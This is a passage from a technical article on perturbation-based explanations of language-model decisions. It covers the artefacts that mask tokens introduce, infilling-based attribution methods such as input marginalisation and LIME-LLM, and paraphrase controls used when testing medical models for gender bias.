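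The shortened texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words, depending on the task. People's score on the passage questions, however, fell from 81 to 32 when they saw the shortened versions, and they preferred these to randomly shortened ones only 54 percent of the time.

The procedure searches for removals that leave the answer unchanged, so it finds much stranger cases than random masking would, and the models tested were far weaker than today's. Even so, the results show that high confidence is no evidence that a model can interpret a masked text. They also show that a word can get a small weight even when the question can't be answered without it. In a passage about two football teams, the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" became unanswerable without "Broncos", but the model's confidence barely changed. A weight near zero for "Broncos" is correct here, because the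 model didn't use the word. Feng and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the model, not the method.

They had less confidence in weights from removing one word at a time once other words were gone. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of one supposedly unimportant word. To fix this, they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed about the same, and the average shortened question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. On the other two tasks, the shortened texts were still under three words long.

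### Mask symbols in today's language models

Two papers from 2026 treat masking as much less of a problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how trivial formatting changes alter the interactions between words in 50 language models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies how interactions change when a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Both papers replace hidden words with what they call a dedicated mask token and state that this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

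This is hard to accept because none of the replacement tokens that Qin and colleagues list is a mask token. For Llama 2 and Mistral models, they used the token for unknown words. For most other models, they used a padding token, which in many Qwen models also marks the end of a text. Developers use padding to bring short texts up to a common length and normally make the model ignore it, so the model has little opportunity to learn what it means. An end-of-text marker separates unrelated documents, so the model may treat a prompt with several of them as a series of unrelated fragments. BERT's mask token, in contrast, appeared millions of times during its training. Another group's paper, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), also uses the padding token to hide words in questions about images.

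The theory behind the two papers doesn't settle the matter. It begins with a proof that a sum of interactions can reproduce the model's score for every masked version of a text. But the sum has as many adjustable terms as the text has masked versions, so it can reproduce any set of scores, whether or not the model can interpret the masked texts. A further result, that only a few interactions matter, assumes that the model performs well on masked inputs and that its confidence doesn't drop sharply as more words are masked, which is what's in dispute.

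The choice of token could also affect comparisons between models. Qin and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to formatting, but in the Qwen3 family, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models received a padding token meant for images, while the smaller models and the 32-billion-parameter model received the end-of-text marker. Their comparisons of Qwen3 models before and after instruction training are safer in this respect, because both models in each pair received the same token.

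The most relevant test comes from Sridhar and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice medical questions from two datasets, replaced up to 90 percent of the words with the string UNKWORDS, and measured how the frequencies of its answers changed:

bias = Σ q(a) · log(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of intact texts for which the model gives answer a, and q(a) is the share of masked texts for which it does. If a model approves half of all intact applications but only 20 percent of masked ones, the bias is 0.19. Changing the removal rule (for text, deleting words instead of masking them) had inconsistent effects across the text, image and table datasets. Retraining on masked inputs reduced the bias on brain scans to less than 0.001, but the retrained language model still had a bias of 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on the other.

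This measure can overstate the damage. A perfect judge who approves 60 percent of applications, if forced to decide on a blank page, would approve every time because approval is the better guess. That judge would have a bias of 0.51 without being confused by the blank page. Sridhar and colleagues also tested a placeholder typed into the text, not the special tokens that the two papers use. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would repeat the BERT comparison on current chat models with those tokens. The claim that mask tokens cause no artefacts is therefore unsupported but not refuted.

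Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that linearly adjusts the model's raw output scores so that its answers to masked texts match its answers to the intact ones. They fit a separate adjustment for each fraction of hidden words. This could remove a penalty that depends only on the number of hidden words, but not the uneven penalty in the example, because the adjustment doesn't depend on which words are hidden. The correction also requires access to the model's output scores.

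### Checks for damage

An experimenter with only a text interface can estimate the penalty by adding a sentence that should have no bearing on the loan, such as "The form has two pages", and hiding only words from that sentence. Any change in the score then probably comes from the damage to the text. She can try several such sentences, since one of them might matter to the model after all. If hiding a filler word changes the score by 0.3, a weight of 0.3 for "nurse" means very little. She can also hide different kinds of filler word, because a penalty that varies between nouns and articles can reorder the weights.

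She can also plot the average score and the total probability of the two answers against the number of hidden words. Chat models sometimes respond to a damaged text by pointing out that something is missing. Then "approve" and "refuse" both become less likely, but the decision score may hardly change because it depends only on their ratio. If the service returns only text, she can instead count the replies that contain neither answer.

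Running part of the experiment under a second removal rule takes little extra work, since deletion and a typed placeholder both work through any interface. The weights needn't match exactly, but if a word has a large positive weight under one rule and a large negative weight under the other, neither is strong evidence of the word's effect. Reversing the question is also useful. If the prompt asks whether the bank should refuse the loan rather than approve it, "no" becomes the favourable answer. If a model tends to answer "no" to any damaged text, its decision about the applicant will then appear to reverse.

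If the tokenizer is public, the experimenter can compare the tokens before and after each removal to see whether any of the remaining words were tokenized differently. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* recommends reporting this check whenever researchers compare models with different tokenizers.

Warning signs in the results include high importance for words such as "the" and "of", weights that nearly all have the same sign, and the same answer to almost every heavily masked text. A word like "of" can have a real effect, but when many such words rank highly, the cause is more likely broken grammar.

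If the checks fail, the easiest change is to hide fewer words at a time, although this doesn't remove a penalty that is the same for every word. Hiding larger units often helps too, because removing a whole sentence usually damages a text less than removing a verb. *TabSHAP*, for example, removes complete entries and leaves the instructions to the model intact. When the question is about single words, the experimenter can replace them with other words so that the model always receives a complete text.

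## Substituting other words

Replacing a word instead of deleting it keeps the sentence whole and avoids inputs like "The applicant steady work and old debts". But the word's weight is then measured relative to the pool of replacements, which also determines how natural the altered texts are.

### Four kinds of pool

The simplest method is to draw substitutes from the model's whole vocabulary, with every entry equally likely. The experimenter needs no second model, and the substitutions are uncorrelated because she draws each one independently. But BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and most of them would turn "The applicant is a nurse" into nonsense such as "The applicant is a beneath". Drawing words in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text favors common words but doesn't produce many more sensible sentences.

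Another option is a fixed neutral word. If "worker" replaces every occupation, the weight of "nurse" is the difference in score between "nurse" and "worker". This is easy to state and takes one extra run per word, but "worker" may have its own effect on the model, and "never" has no obvious neutral substitute. Software often uses a fixed placeholder string instead, which has the same problems as other placeholders. The lime package, which implements LIME, can replace words with "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them when the user wants separate weights for repeated words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also uses placeholders, replacing sentences with end-of-text tokens in one of its comparison methods.

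A third pool contains words similar in meaning to the original. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* uses a separate language model to generate synonyms and substitutes them one at a time. It also suggests finding similar words with word2vec, an older program that represents words as lists of numbers. Synonyms show whether the exact wording matters, but not whether the meaning does. If a review classifier depends heavily on "terrible", replacing it with "awful" may hardly change the score, so "terrible" would get a weight near zero. Word2vec's suggestions also need checking, since "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and can be listed as similar words.

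The fourth pool consists of words that are likely in the gap according to a language model. Drawing substitutes from this pool is called infilling, and most recent work on substitution uses it.

### Replacing a word by its expectation

Two research groups proposed averaging over likely replacements in 2020. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, defined a word's weight as

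wᵢ = f(x) − Σ q(v) · f(x with v in place of word i)

Here f(x) is the score of the original text, and q(v) is the probability that a language model assigns to word v in that position, given the rest of the text. The weight is the original score minus the average score over likely replacements. Harbecke and Alt used the probability of a class as the score.

They wanted to keep the effect of broken grammar out of the weights. In their example, a classifier labels every ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting words then makes nearly every word of a positive review look important and every word of a negative review look unimportant.

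Harbecke and Alt trained RoBERTa classifiers and used BERT to generate 100 replacements for each word. One film review read "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Of the methods they compared, only theirs gave "forced" a high weight. BERT's replacements for it included "familiar", "warm", "cold" and "beautiful". The classifier's probability that the review was negative stayed near 1 with "cold" but fell below 0.001 with "warm" or "beautiful". Deleting the word couldn't reveal this effect because it didn't put a favourable word in its place.

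The new weights' correlation with deletion weights averaged 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The choice of replacement matters, but a low correlation doesn't show which weights are better. Harbecke and Alt acknowledged that there was no general test for explanation methods and that their experiments were not exhaustive.

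Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used the same average but took log-odds afterwards:

wᵢ = log-odds(p(x)) − log-odds(Σ q(v) · p(x with v in place of word i))

where p is the probability of the predicted class. They called this input marginalisation. In the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Over 500 reviews, words that people had tagged as neutral received an average weight of 0.053 from input marginalisation and 0.175 from the padding method.

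The method also found that "bit" counted against the negative label in negative reviews that called something a "bit" disappointing, an effect that padding missed. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the contrast with stronger words, such as "very", that could have appeared instead.

Averaging over the whole vocabulary would take 30,522 runs of the classifier per word. Kim and colleagues kept only replacements with a probability above 0.00001, which left 791 per word on average and gave almost identical weights. A 200-word loan application would still take about 158,000 runs. Drawing 100 replacements per word, as Harbecke and Alt did, reduces this to 20,000.

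### Other endings for "not good"

The two-word review "not good" shows how much the pool of substitute words matters. The model scores it −2 and scores "not" alone −0.5. Suppose that it scores "not great" −1 and "not bad" +1, and that a language model predicting the word after "not" gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "great" 0.2 and "bad" 0.3.

| What replaces "good" | Average score after replacement | Weight of "good" |
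|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| "good", "great" or "bad", equally likely | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| The same three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| "great" or "bad" in the ratio 2 to 3 | +0.2 | −2.2 |

A fixed replacement would give −1 with "great" and −3 with "bad". All these numbers are correct, so the experimenter should report the pool of replacement words along with the weight.

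The last weight in the table is exactly twice the one above it. When the pool contains the original word, the language model puts "good" back half of the time, and the score doesn't change in those cases. In general, if the experimenter averages the scores themselves,

weight with the original in the pool = (1 − q) × weight with the original excluded

where q is the probability of the original word. If the language model were 95 percent sure of "good" and divided the rest between "great" and "bad" in the same ratio, the weight would shrink from −2.2 to −0.11. Nothing about the model under study would have changed.

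The average also does not show how much the replacements differ. Harbecke and Alt therefore proposed also reporting the standard deviation of the scores, which is 1.3 for the pool with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It describes the position rather than the word now in it. A large value means the model is sensitive to which word fills the position, even if favourable and unfavourable replacements cancel out in the average.

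### Predictable words look unimportant

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, made this shrinkage their main objection to input marginalisation. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 and "air" 0.9877, and both words received weights near zero. Weights that describe a classifier should change when the classifier does, but these stayed near zero when the researchers randomised its last layer three times.

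BERT's top prediction for a missing word was the original word 49 percent of the time in film reviews, 59 percent in sentence pairs and 65 percent in longer passages with questions. Its correct predictions had an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues concluded that a word with a probability of 0.81 could have a weight of at most 0.19.

That ceiling applies to differences in probability, but differences in log-odds, which Kim and colleagues used, shrink less. Suppose a model approves a loan with probability 0.99 if the application contains "never" and 0.5 with any other word in its place, and BERT gives "never" a probability of 0.8. Averaging over BERT's predictions lowers the approval probability from 0.99 to 0.892, a drop of only 0.098. The base-2 log-odds fall from 6.6 to 3.0, which gives a weight of 3.6. If BERT gives "never" a probability of 0.9997, the weight falls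 to about 0.02. The objection is strong for words that BERT is nearly certain of and weaker for words that are merely likely. The order of the steps also matters, because averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would give a weight of 1.3 in the first case.

A small weight for "air" is correct when measuring how much information the word added to the rest of the sentence, because a reader could have guessed it, but it is an error when finding which words the classifier uses. Auditors of a loan model usually want to know which words it uses, so they should normally leave the original word out of the pool.

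Excluding the original word from the candidates doesn't always work. Pham and colleagues point out that the remaining candidates for "hot" in "hot air balloons" have almost no combined probability, and BERT's next suggestion was "compressed air balloons". The text is then off-distribution again, which infilling was meant to prevent. They suggest the method may be more useful for whole phrases. Replacing "hot air balloons" as a unit allows "lunch" or "small boats", which are ordinary things to prepare.

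A recent variant lets the model under study supply the probabilities. A chat model predicts text from left to right, so it doesn't directly give the probability of a word in the middle of a prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* calculates it with Bayes' rule:

q(v) ∝ P(v | text before) · P(text after | text before, v)

A candidate replacement is likely if it follows naturally from the text before it and makes the text after it likely. The method needs log-probabilities for the prompt, which are easily available only to people who run the model themselves. The current version also sums over the entire vocabulary.

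In tests on eight small models and seven prompts, weights near zero mostly belonged to words that the rest of the prompt determined, as the shrinkage formula predicts. In one prompt that began with "Passage", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct split the word into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative weight because the model preferred "entence" in its place. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" turned the model's garbled reply into a coherent one, and the nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well.

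### Whether natural replacements give better weights

Kim and colleagues tested their weights by replacing the highest-weighted words with words predicted by BERT and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Lower scores are better. On 700 reviews, input marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for the unknown-word token.

Pham and colleagues reproduced this ranking but found that the test favoured input marginalisation. When they deleted the highest-weighted words instead of replacing them, simple deletion had the best score (0.424) and input marginalisation the worst (0.473). Each test favoured weights computed by altering the text in the same way as the test did. The evaluation in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also replaces words, so its good results may be partly due to this match.

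They then ran tests that they considered free of this bias. In one, they deleted the highest-weighted tenth of the words from every review, trained new classifiers on the shortened reviews and measured their accuracy. A larger drop suggests that the deleted words were more informative about the label. Accuracy fell from 92.6 percent to 74.6 with deletion weights and 76.2 with input marginalisation. The differences between the two methods were not statistically significant when larger fractions were removed or when BERT replaced the words. In all three datasets, deletion weights also overlapped more with the words people had highlighted. They found no evidence that input marginalisation was better.

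A likely reason is that removing one word leaves little for infilling to repair. Removing one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 points, whereas removing about half of the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps, results on the retraining test improved at every fraction of deleted words they tried. With the top 30 percent of words deleted, retrained accuracy was 70.8 percent for the infilled version and 77.5 percent for ordinary LIME (lower is better). Agreement with human highlights did not improve.

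This version of LIME always filled each gap with BERT's most likely word, so it must have put many of the hidden words back, which shrinks their weights. Even so, the results suggest that infilling is worthwhile when each trial hides many words, as in a reverse-correlation experiment, and much less so when it hides one.

### How the infilling model's habits enter the weights

Kim and colleagues also compared several pools of replacement words on the same classifier. Choosing uniformly from the vocabulary gave an inaccurate picture, and choosing by word frequency gave a slightly clearer but still misleading one. With ordinary BERT as the infilling model, "movie" had a weight of 0.631 and "film" 0.256 in their examples. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the weights fell to 0.321 and 0.007. They judged the lower weights more reasonable because neither word should affect a review's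 sentiment.

That judgement assumes the classifier behaves sensibly, which the weights are supposed to test. Part of the drop also has a simpler explanation. A language model trained on film reviews gives the word "film" a higher probability, so it puts the word back more often, which shrinks the word's weight.

Filling several gaps at once creates another problem, because the infilling model reads the surviving words before it writes. Suppose a loan model ignores the word "bankruptcy" but gives "nurse" +0.5 and "gambler" −1.2. The infilling model always writes "nurse" in an empty occupation slot when "bankruptcy" is hidden. When "bankruptcy" is visible, it writes "gambler" half of the time, so the average effect of that slot falls from +0.5 to −0.35. If the slot is empty in half of the trials, the estimated weight of "bankruptcy" is

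0.5 × (−0.35 − 0.5) = −0.425

The loan model appears to penalise bankruptcy, but the association between bankruptcy and gambling exists only in the infilling model. Drawing each word independently would remove this association, but running more trials wouldn't.

The experimenter can detect this if she saves the inserted words. A second regression that also includes the inserted occupations as variables would attribute the effect to "gambler" and give "bankruptcy" a weight near zero.

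### The LIME-LLM experiment

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) makes a strong case for infilling with a modern language model. The method keeps LIME's linear surrogate but uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill in the masked words. Claude writes exactly one text for each mask pattern and must leave the unmasked words unchanged.

The method generates 20 texts for each explanation. Claude is instructed to preserve the classifier's original label in ten of them ("neutral infill") and to push the other ten towards a different label ("boundary infill"). The boundary masks favour words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words. The prompt forbids replacing these with synonyms, because Claude might otherwise change "terrible" to "poor" and leave the label as it was. The regression gives more weight to texts that share many words with the original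 and have a similar meaning.

Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers' decisions on 150 correctly classified texts, 50 from each of three datasets. They used both positive and negative film reviews from SST-2, but only the hateful and offensive social media posts from HateXplain and only the ungrammatical sentences from CoLA.

They compared the weights with annotations of the words that justify each label. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a word marked as important has a higher weight than an unmarked one, so random weights score 0.5. The second measure, PR-AUC, penalises unmarked words among the highest-weighted ones more heavily than ROC-AUC does. The comparison methods included Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals, and LLiMe, which has a language model paraphrase the text freely.

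| Method | SST-2 ROC | SST-2 PR | HateXplain ROC | HateXplain PR | CoLA ROC | CoLA PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.312 | 0.391 | 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.627 | 0.485 | 0.598 | 0.457 |

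LIME-LLM had the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, between 34 and 135 percent above LIME, but it had the highest PR-AUC only on CoLA. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the lower PR-AUC scores to infilling, which they say spreads importance over whole phrases. They conclude that the main limit on this type of explanation is the quality of the altered texts, not the complexity of the surrogate.

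Claude wrote all 20 texts in one call, so the whole experiment took 150 calls and just under an hour, compared with 3,550 calls and 11 hours for LLiMe. Needing only 20 responses per explanation, instead of LIME's default 5,000, is a real advantage if the model under study is itself a large commercial model.

### Problems with the comparison

The LIME scores are suspicious. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences give no signal on CoLA, but weights with no signal would score about 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255. A score that far below chance means LIME consistently gave the marked words lower weights than the others. Reversing the sign of every weight would raise LIME to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than LIME-LLM on both.

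A reversed sign could simply mean that LIME explained the wrong class. According to its documentation, the lime package explains class 1 by default. Class 1 is "normal" in HateXplain, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain*, and "grammatical" in CoLA. The experiment excluded both classes, so weights for class 1 would tend to have the wrong sign on every text from these two datasets. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive", so about half of the texts would have the wrong sign and the score would be close to 0.5. The reported score is 0.510. This explanation fits all three results, but it is a guess, since the paper doesn't show which class LIME explained.

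Other details cast doubt on the baseline. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the documentation gives 25 for text, which is equivalent to Mardaoui and Garreau's 0.25 on a different scale. LIME also did better than chance when Pham and colleagues compared it with human highlights, using a similar classifier and film reviews from the same source. People had marked 48 percent of the words LIME selected, compared with 37 percent of all words.

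LLiMe also scores below chance on all three datasets. It failed to produce valid explanations for 86 percent of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked paraphrases of toxic posts. Its score there may therefore be based on only about seven texts. These numbers are weak evidence that controlled infilling is better than free paraphrasing.

Another problem is that the benchmark measures agreement with annotators, not faithfulness. If a classifier had learned to use the word "film", a correct explanation would highlight "film" and lose points. The main text describes the SST-2 and CoLA annotations as human, but according to an appendix, an earlier version of Claude generated them and two people checked them. Claude may therefore have done well partly because it agreed with its earlier version.

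The instructions about labels make this more likely. Suppose the ten boundary masks always hide "terrible" and hide "plot" half of the time, while the ten neutral masks hide each word half of the time. Suppose also that Claude always succeeds, so the label changes in every boundary text and in no neutral text. "Terrible" remains in five texts, which all keep the label, and is hidden in 15, five of which keep it. Its weight is therefore 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while the weight of "plot" is zero. These weights would be the same even if the classifier ignored what replaced "terrible" and reacted to something Claude wrote elsewhere. The procedure can therefore reproduce the importance used to choose the masks.

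One could easily check how much this matters by replacing the classifier's output with the label Claude was aiming for and fitting the weights again. If agreement with the annotators hardly changed, the weights would depend little on the classifier. Pham and colleagues used infills with no target label, which brought LIME no closer to human highlights, as one would expect if much of LIME-LLM's gain came from the labels.

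Twenty texts are also too few to determine every weight in a typical surrogate. Film reviews in this dataset average about 20 tokens, so a surrogate with one weight per token and a constant has about 21 numbers to estimate. Penalizing large weights still produces an answer, but that answer depends partly on the penalty. If each word is hidden in half of the texts and half of the labels change, chance gives each weight a standard error of about 0.22. The published table has confidence intervals for LIME but not for LIME-LLM. With only 50 reviews, LIME-LLM's lead of 0.016 over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is weak evidence that it is better.

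The choice of infilling model also changed the results. Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.626 to 0.550 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score was about the same as with Claude on SST-2, higher on HateXplain, and lower on CoLA.

LIME-LLM has a sensible design, because keeping the unmasked words fixed and writing one text per mask pattern lets the experimenter relate each response to a definite set of words. It also had a higher ROC-AUC than Partition SHAP on all three datasets, and that comparison doesn't depend on the suspicious baseline. But the experiment doesn't show that LIME-LLM's weights describe the classifiers more accurately.

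### Choosing a pool in practice

When the question is about one kind of word, the experimenter can often write the list of substitutes herself instead of using an infilling model. To find out how the word "nurse" affects a loan model's decisions, she can list 20 occupations and use them in the proportions found among the bank's customers. For "never", the list might be "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". Substituting from such a list leaves the rest of the application unchanged, and anyone can inspect the list.

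When a researcher wants weights for every word in a long text, infilling is more practical. The infilling model's input should not indicate which decision is under study or which answer to aim for. The model should not be able to return the original word unless the researcher wants to measure how much information that word adds. For words with no plausible replacement, such as "air" in "hot air balloons", she can replace the whole phrase.

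Repeating part of the experiment with a different infilling model shows how much the weights depend on the choice of model. If "nurse" has a positive weight with both models, the result is more convincing. If the sign changes, the saved replacements will usually show why. For example, one model may have replaced "nurse" with "surgeon" and the other with "waiter".

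## Paraphrasing, as a source of variation and as a control

A paraphrase can change every word of a sentence and still mean the same thing, unlike a single-word substitution such as replacing "nurse" with "waiter" in a loan application. Language models write fluent paraphrases on request, so an experimenter can easily collect hundreds. She can treat them like masked texts and look for the changes that went with higher or lower scores, but they work considerably better as a control, to measure how much the score moves when nothing important has changed.

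### Features that change together

Suppose a loan model gives these scores to four descriptions of the same payment record:

| Text | Contains "never" | First person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have never missed a payment. | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| I never miss my payments. | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| The applicant has made every payment on time. | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| All of the applicant's payments arrived on time. | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

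A linear surrogate with one weight for each feature fits these scores perfectly if the constant is 0.4 and the two weights add up to 0.6. The weights could be 0.6 and 0, 0 and 0.6, or 2 and −1.4. Fitting with a mild ridge penalty would give about 0.3 for each, but only because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares.

A fifth text that has "never" without the first person, "The applicant has never missed a payment", would separate the two effects, which more paraphrases of the same kind would not do. If it scores +0.4, "never" has no effect and the first person accounts for the whole difference.

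A language model may rarely write that fifth text unprompted, because making a sentence more formal tends to change its pronouns, vocabulary and structure together. Mihaila and colleagues gave this as their reason for keeping the unmasked words fixed in LIME-LLM. If two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, an experimenter can still separate their effects with more data. A correlation of r between the features multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.95 requires about ten times as many paraphrases for the same precision.

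Features she didn't think to record are harder to deal with. If her regression has a column for "never" but none for the first person, it assigns the full 0.6 to "never", and nothing in the output looks wrong.

### How LLiMe builds and uses its sentences

Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, replaced LIME's word deletion with a language model that writes new sentences. They objected that deletion can only produce subsets of the original words, which may all fall into the same class and reveal little about where the classifier changes its answer. The classifier's responses guide the language model, and the procedure ensures that the new sentences cover all the classes. The fitting builds on LIME's, representing each sentence as a bag of words and using a linear surrogate. A language model then writes an explanation and proposes edits that would influence the classifier's decision.

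A bag-of-words surrogate fitted to paraphrases can give weights to words outside the original text, which masking cannot do. But this adds weights to estimate. According to Mihaila and colleagues, LLiMe's developers recommend about 30 sentences. Thirty free rewrites of a sentence could easily contain 100 different words, which would leave the surrogate with over three times as many weights as responses. The surrogate also has no weights for word order or tone, so it attributes any effect of these to whichever words changed at the same time.

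Covering all the classes creates another difficulty, because a sentence that moves a competent classifier to another class is often not a paraphrase. To make a positive review negative, the language model will probably change several words to ones it associates with negative reviews, whether or not the classifier uses them. LLiMe scored below chance in the LIME-LLM comparison, although that comparison had problems. LLiMe's proposed edits seem more useful than its weights, since anyone can make the edits and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

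Researchers working with pictures have found a way to fit a surrogate when everything changes at once. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, used generative models that alter a whole photograph, so there is no mask pattern of kept and removed segments. They give each segment a score for how little it changed:

r = 1 − (distance between old and new segment) / (largest possible distance)

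The surrogate then predicts the classifier's output from these scores. An experimenter could do the same for text by scoring how similar each sentence of an application is to the original. This still would not separate features that change together. Ademi and colleagues see it as an advantage that their generator changes correlated features together, and accept that the result explains both the model and the data distribution. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses the word "never" needs to separate the model's behavior from the data distribution.

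A researcher can choose which features to vary in advance and ask a language model for every combination, as in a vignette experiment. With two features, such as the word "never" and the first person, this gives four versions of the sentence. The researcher should then check the versions for other differences, such as length or formality, because the language model may have changed those too.

### Why an edit needs a control

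Substitution has a related problem, which paraphrases can help to measure. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that if a model changes its diagnosis when "male" becomes "female" in a patient's description, then without a control it is unsafe to conclude that gender is the cause. There are many ways to put gender into words. The experimenter could change the pronouns, change "28M" to "28F" or add a line that states the patient's gender. Each version also changes incidental properties of the text, such as how common its words are.

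Every edit is therefore what epidemiologists call a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with a particular wording. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if all the wordings have the same effect. One remedy is to try many wordings and show that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of rewording alone and test whether the gender edit has a larger effect.

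The control is a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens as the edit under study. This share is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rewrites the original and receives feedback on how many tokens it changed. It has up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target. If it fails, the researchers use the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target. In one case, swapping the patient's gender changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

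The paraphrase must change about as much text as the edit it is compared with, because larger changes have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical cases for Llama-3.1-8B, changing 5 percent of the tokens flipped 6 percent of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, and changing 60 percent flipped 14 percent. If the paraphrase changed much more or much less text than the edit, the difference in size would hide or exaggerate the edit's effect.

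### Flip rates and graded measures

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. Yang and colleagues also used graded measures that compare the probabilities of all the answers before and after an edit. One of these is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average,

JSD = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M)

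where the sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02. The flip rate would not register this change.

With a graded measure, each case has a score for the edit and a score for its paraphrase. The researchers subtract the paraphrase's score from the edit's and use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. For flip rates, they use the bootstrap, resampling the cases many times with replacement and counting how often the edits' flip rate is no longer higher than the paraphrases'.

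The first experiment used the 919 cases that remained from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. The two models were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Measure | Gender swap | Paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Answers flipped | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 8B | Average divergence | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
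| 70B | Answers flipped | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |
| 70B | Average divergence | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

In the smaller model, paraphrasing flipped nearly as many answers as changing the gender, which flipped 14.9 percent. Without the paraphrase control, that figure would look like strong evidence of gender bias. The larger model reacted more to gender than to the paraphrase, but only by 1.4 percentage points, or about 13 cases.

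### The MedPerturb reanalysis

MedPerturb is a test of how language models' medical decisions change with a patient's gender and writing style. The original study reported that such changes influenced the models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated its first case study with paraphrase controls. The case study has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language such as "maybe", or added "colorful" language such as exclamations.

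Two Llama models and five measures brought the total to 120 tests. The researchers corrected for multiple testing by requiring a p-value below about 0.004. Only five tests met this threshold, all for colorful language and the smaller model. The largest effect was on the question about managing at home, where colorful language changed answers 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit met the threshold in any test. A simpler control, repeating the question unedited, was less strict. Of the 14 effects that exceeded it, 12 did not exceed the paraphrase.

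The gender results have well-matched controls, since 196 of the 200 paraphrases were within half a point of their targets. The style edits were much harder to match because they typically rewrote more than half of the text. Of the 196 paraphrases with targets above 20 percent, only 43 came close enough, and the others fell short by an average of 27 points. Because these paraphrases changed too little text, a style edit could more easily have a larger effect than its control. This makes the absence of an effect for uncertain language more convincing and the effect of colorful language somewhat less convincing. But half of the paraphrases used as controls for colorful language reached at least 97 percent of their targets, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

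To check that the procedure was not too strict to find anything, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had no clear effect.

These checks show that the procedure can find a huge effect, but not that it can find a small one. Suppose an edit and its paraphrase each have a 14 percent chance of flipping an answer, independently of each other. In 100 cases, the edit would then have to flip about 13 more answers than the paraphrase to pass a significance threshold of 0.004.

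### Why graded measures detect more

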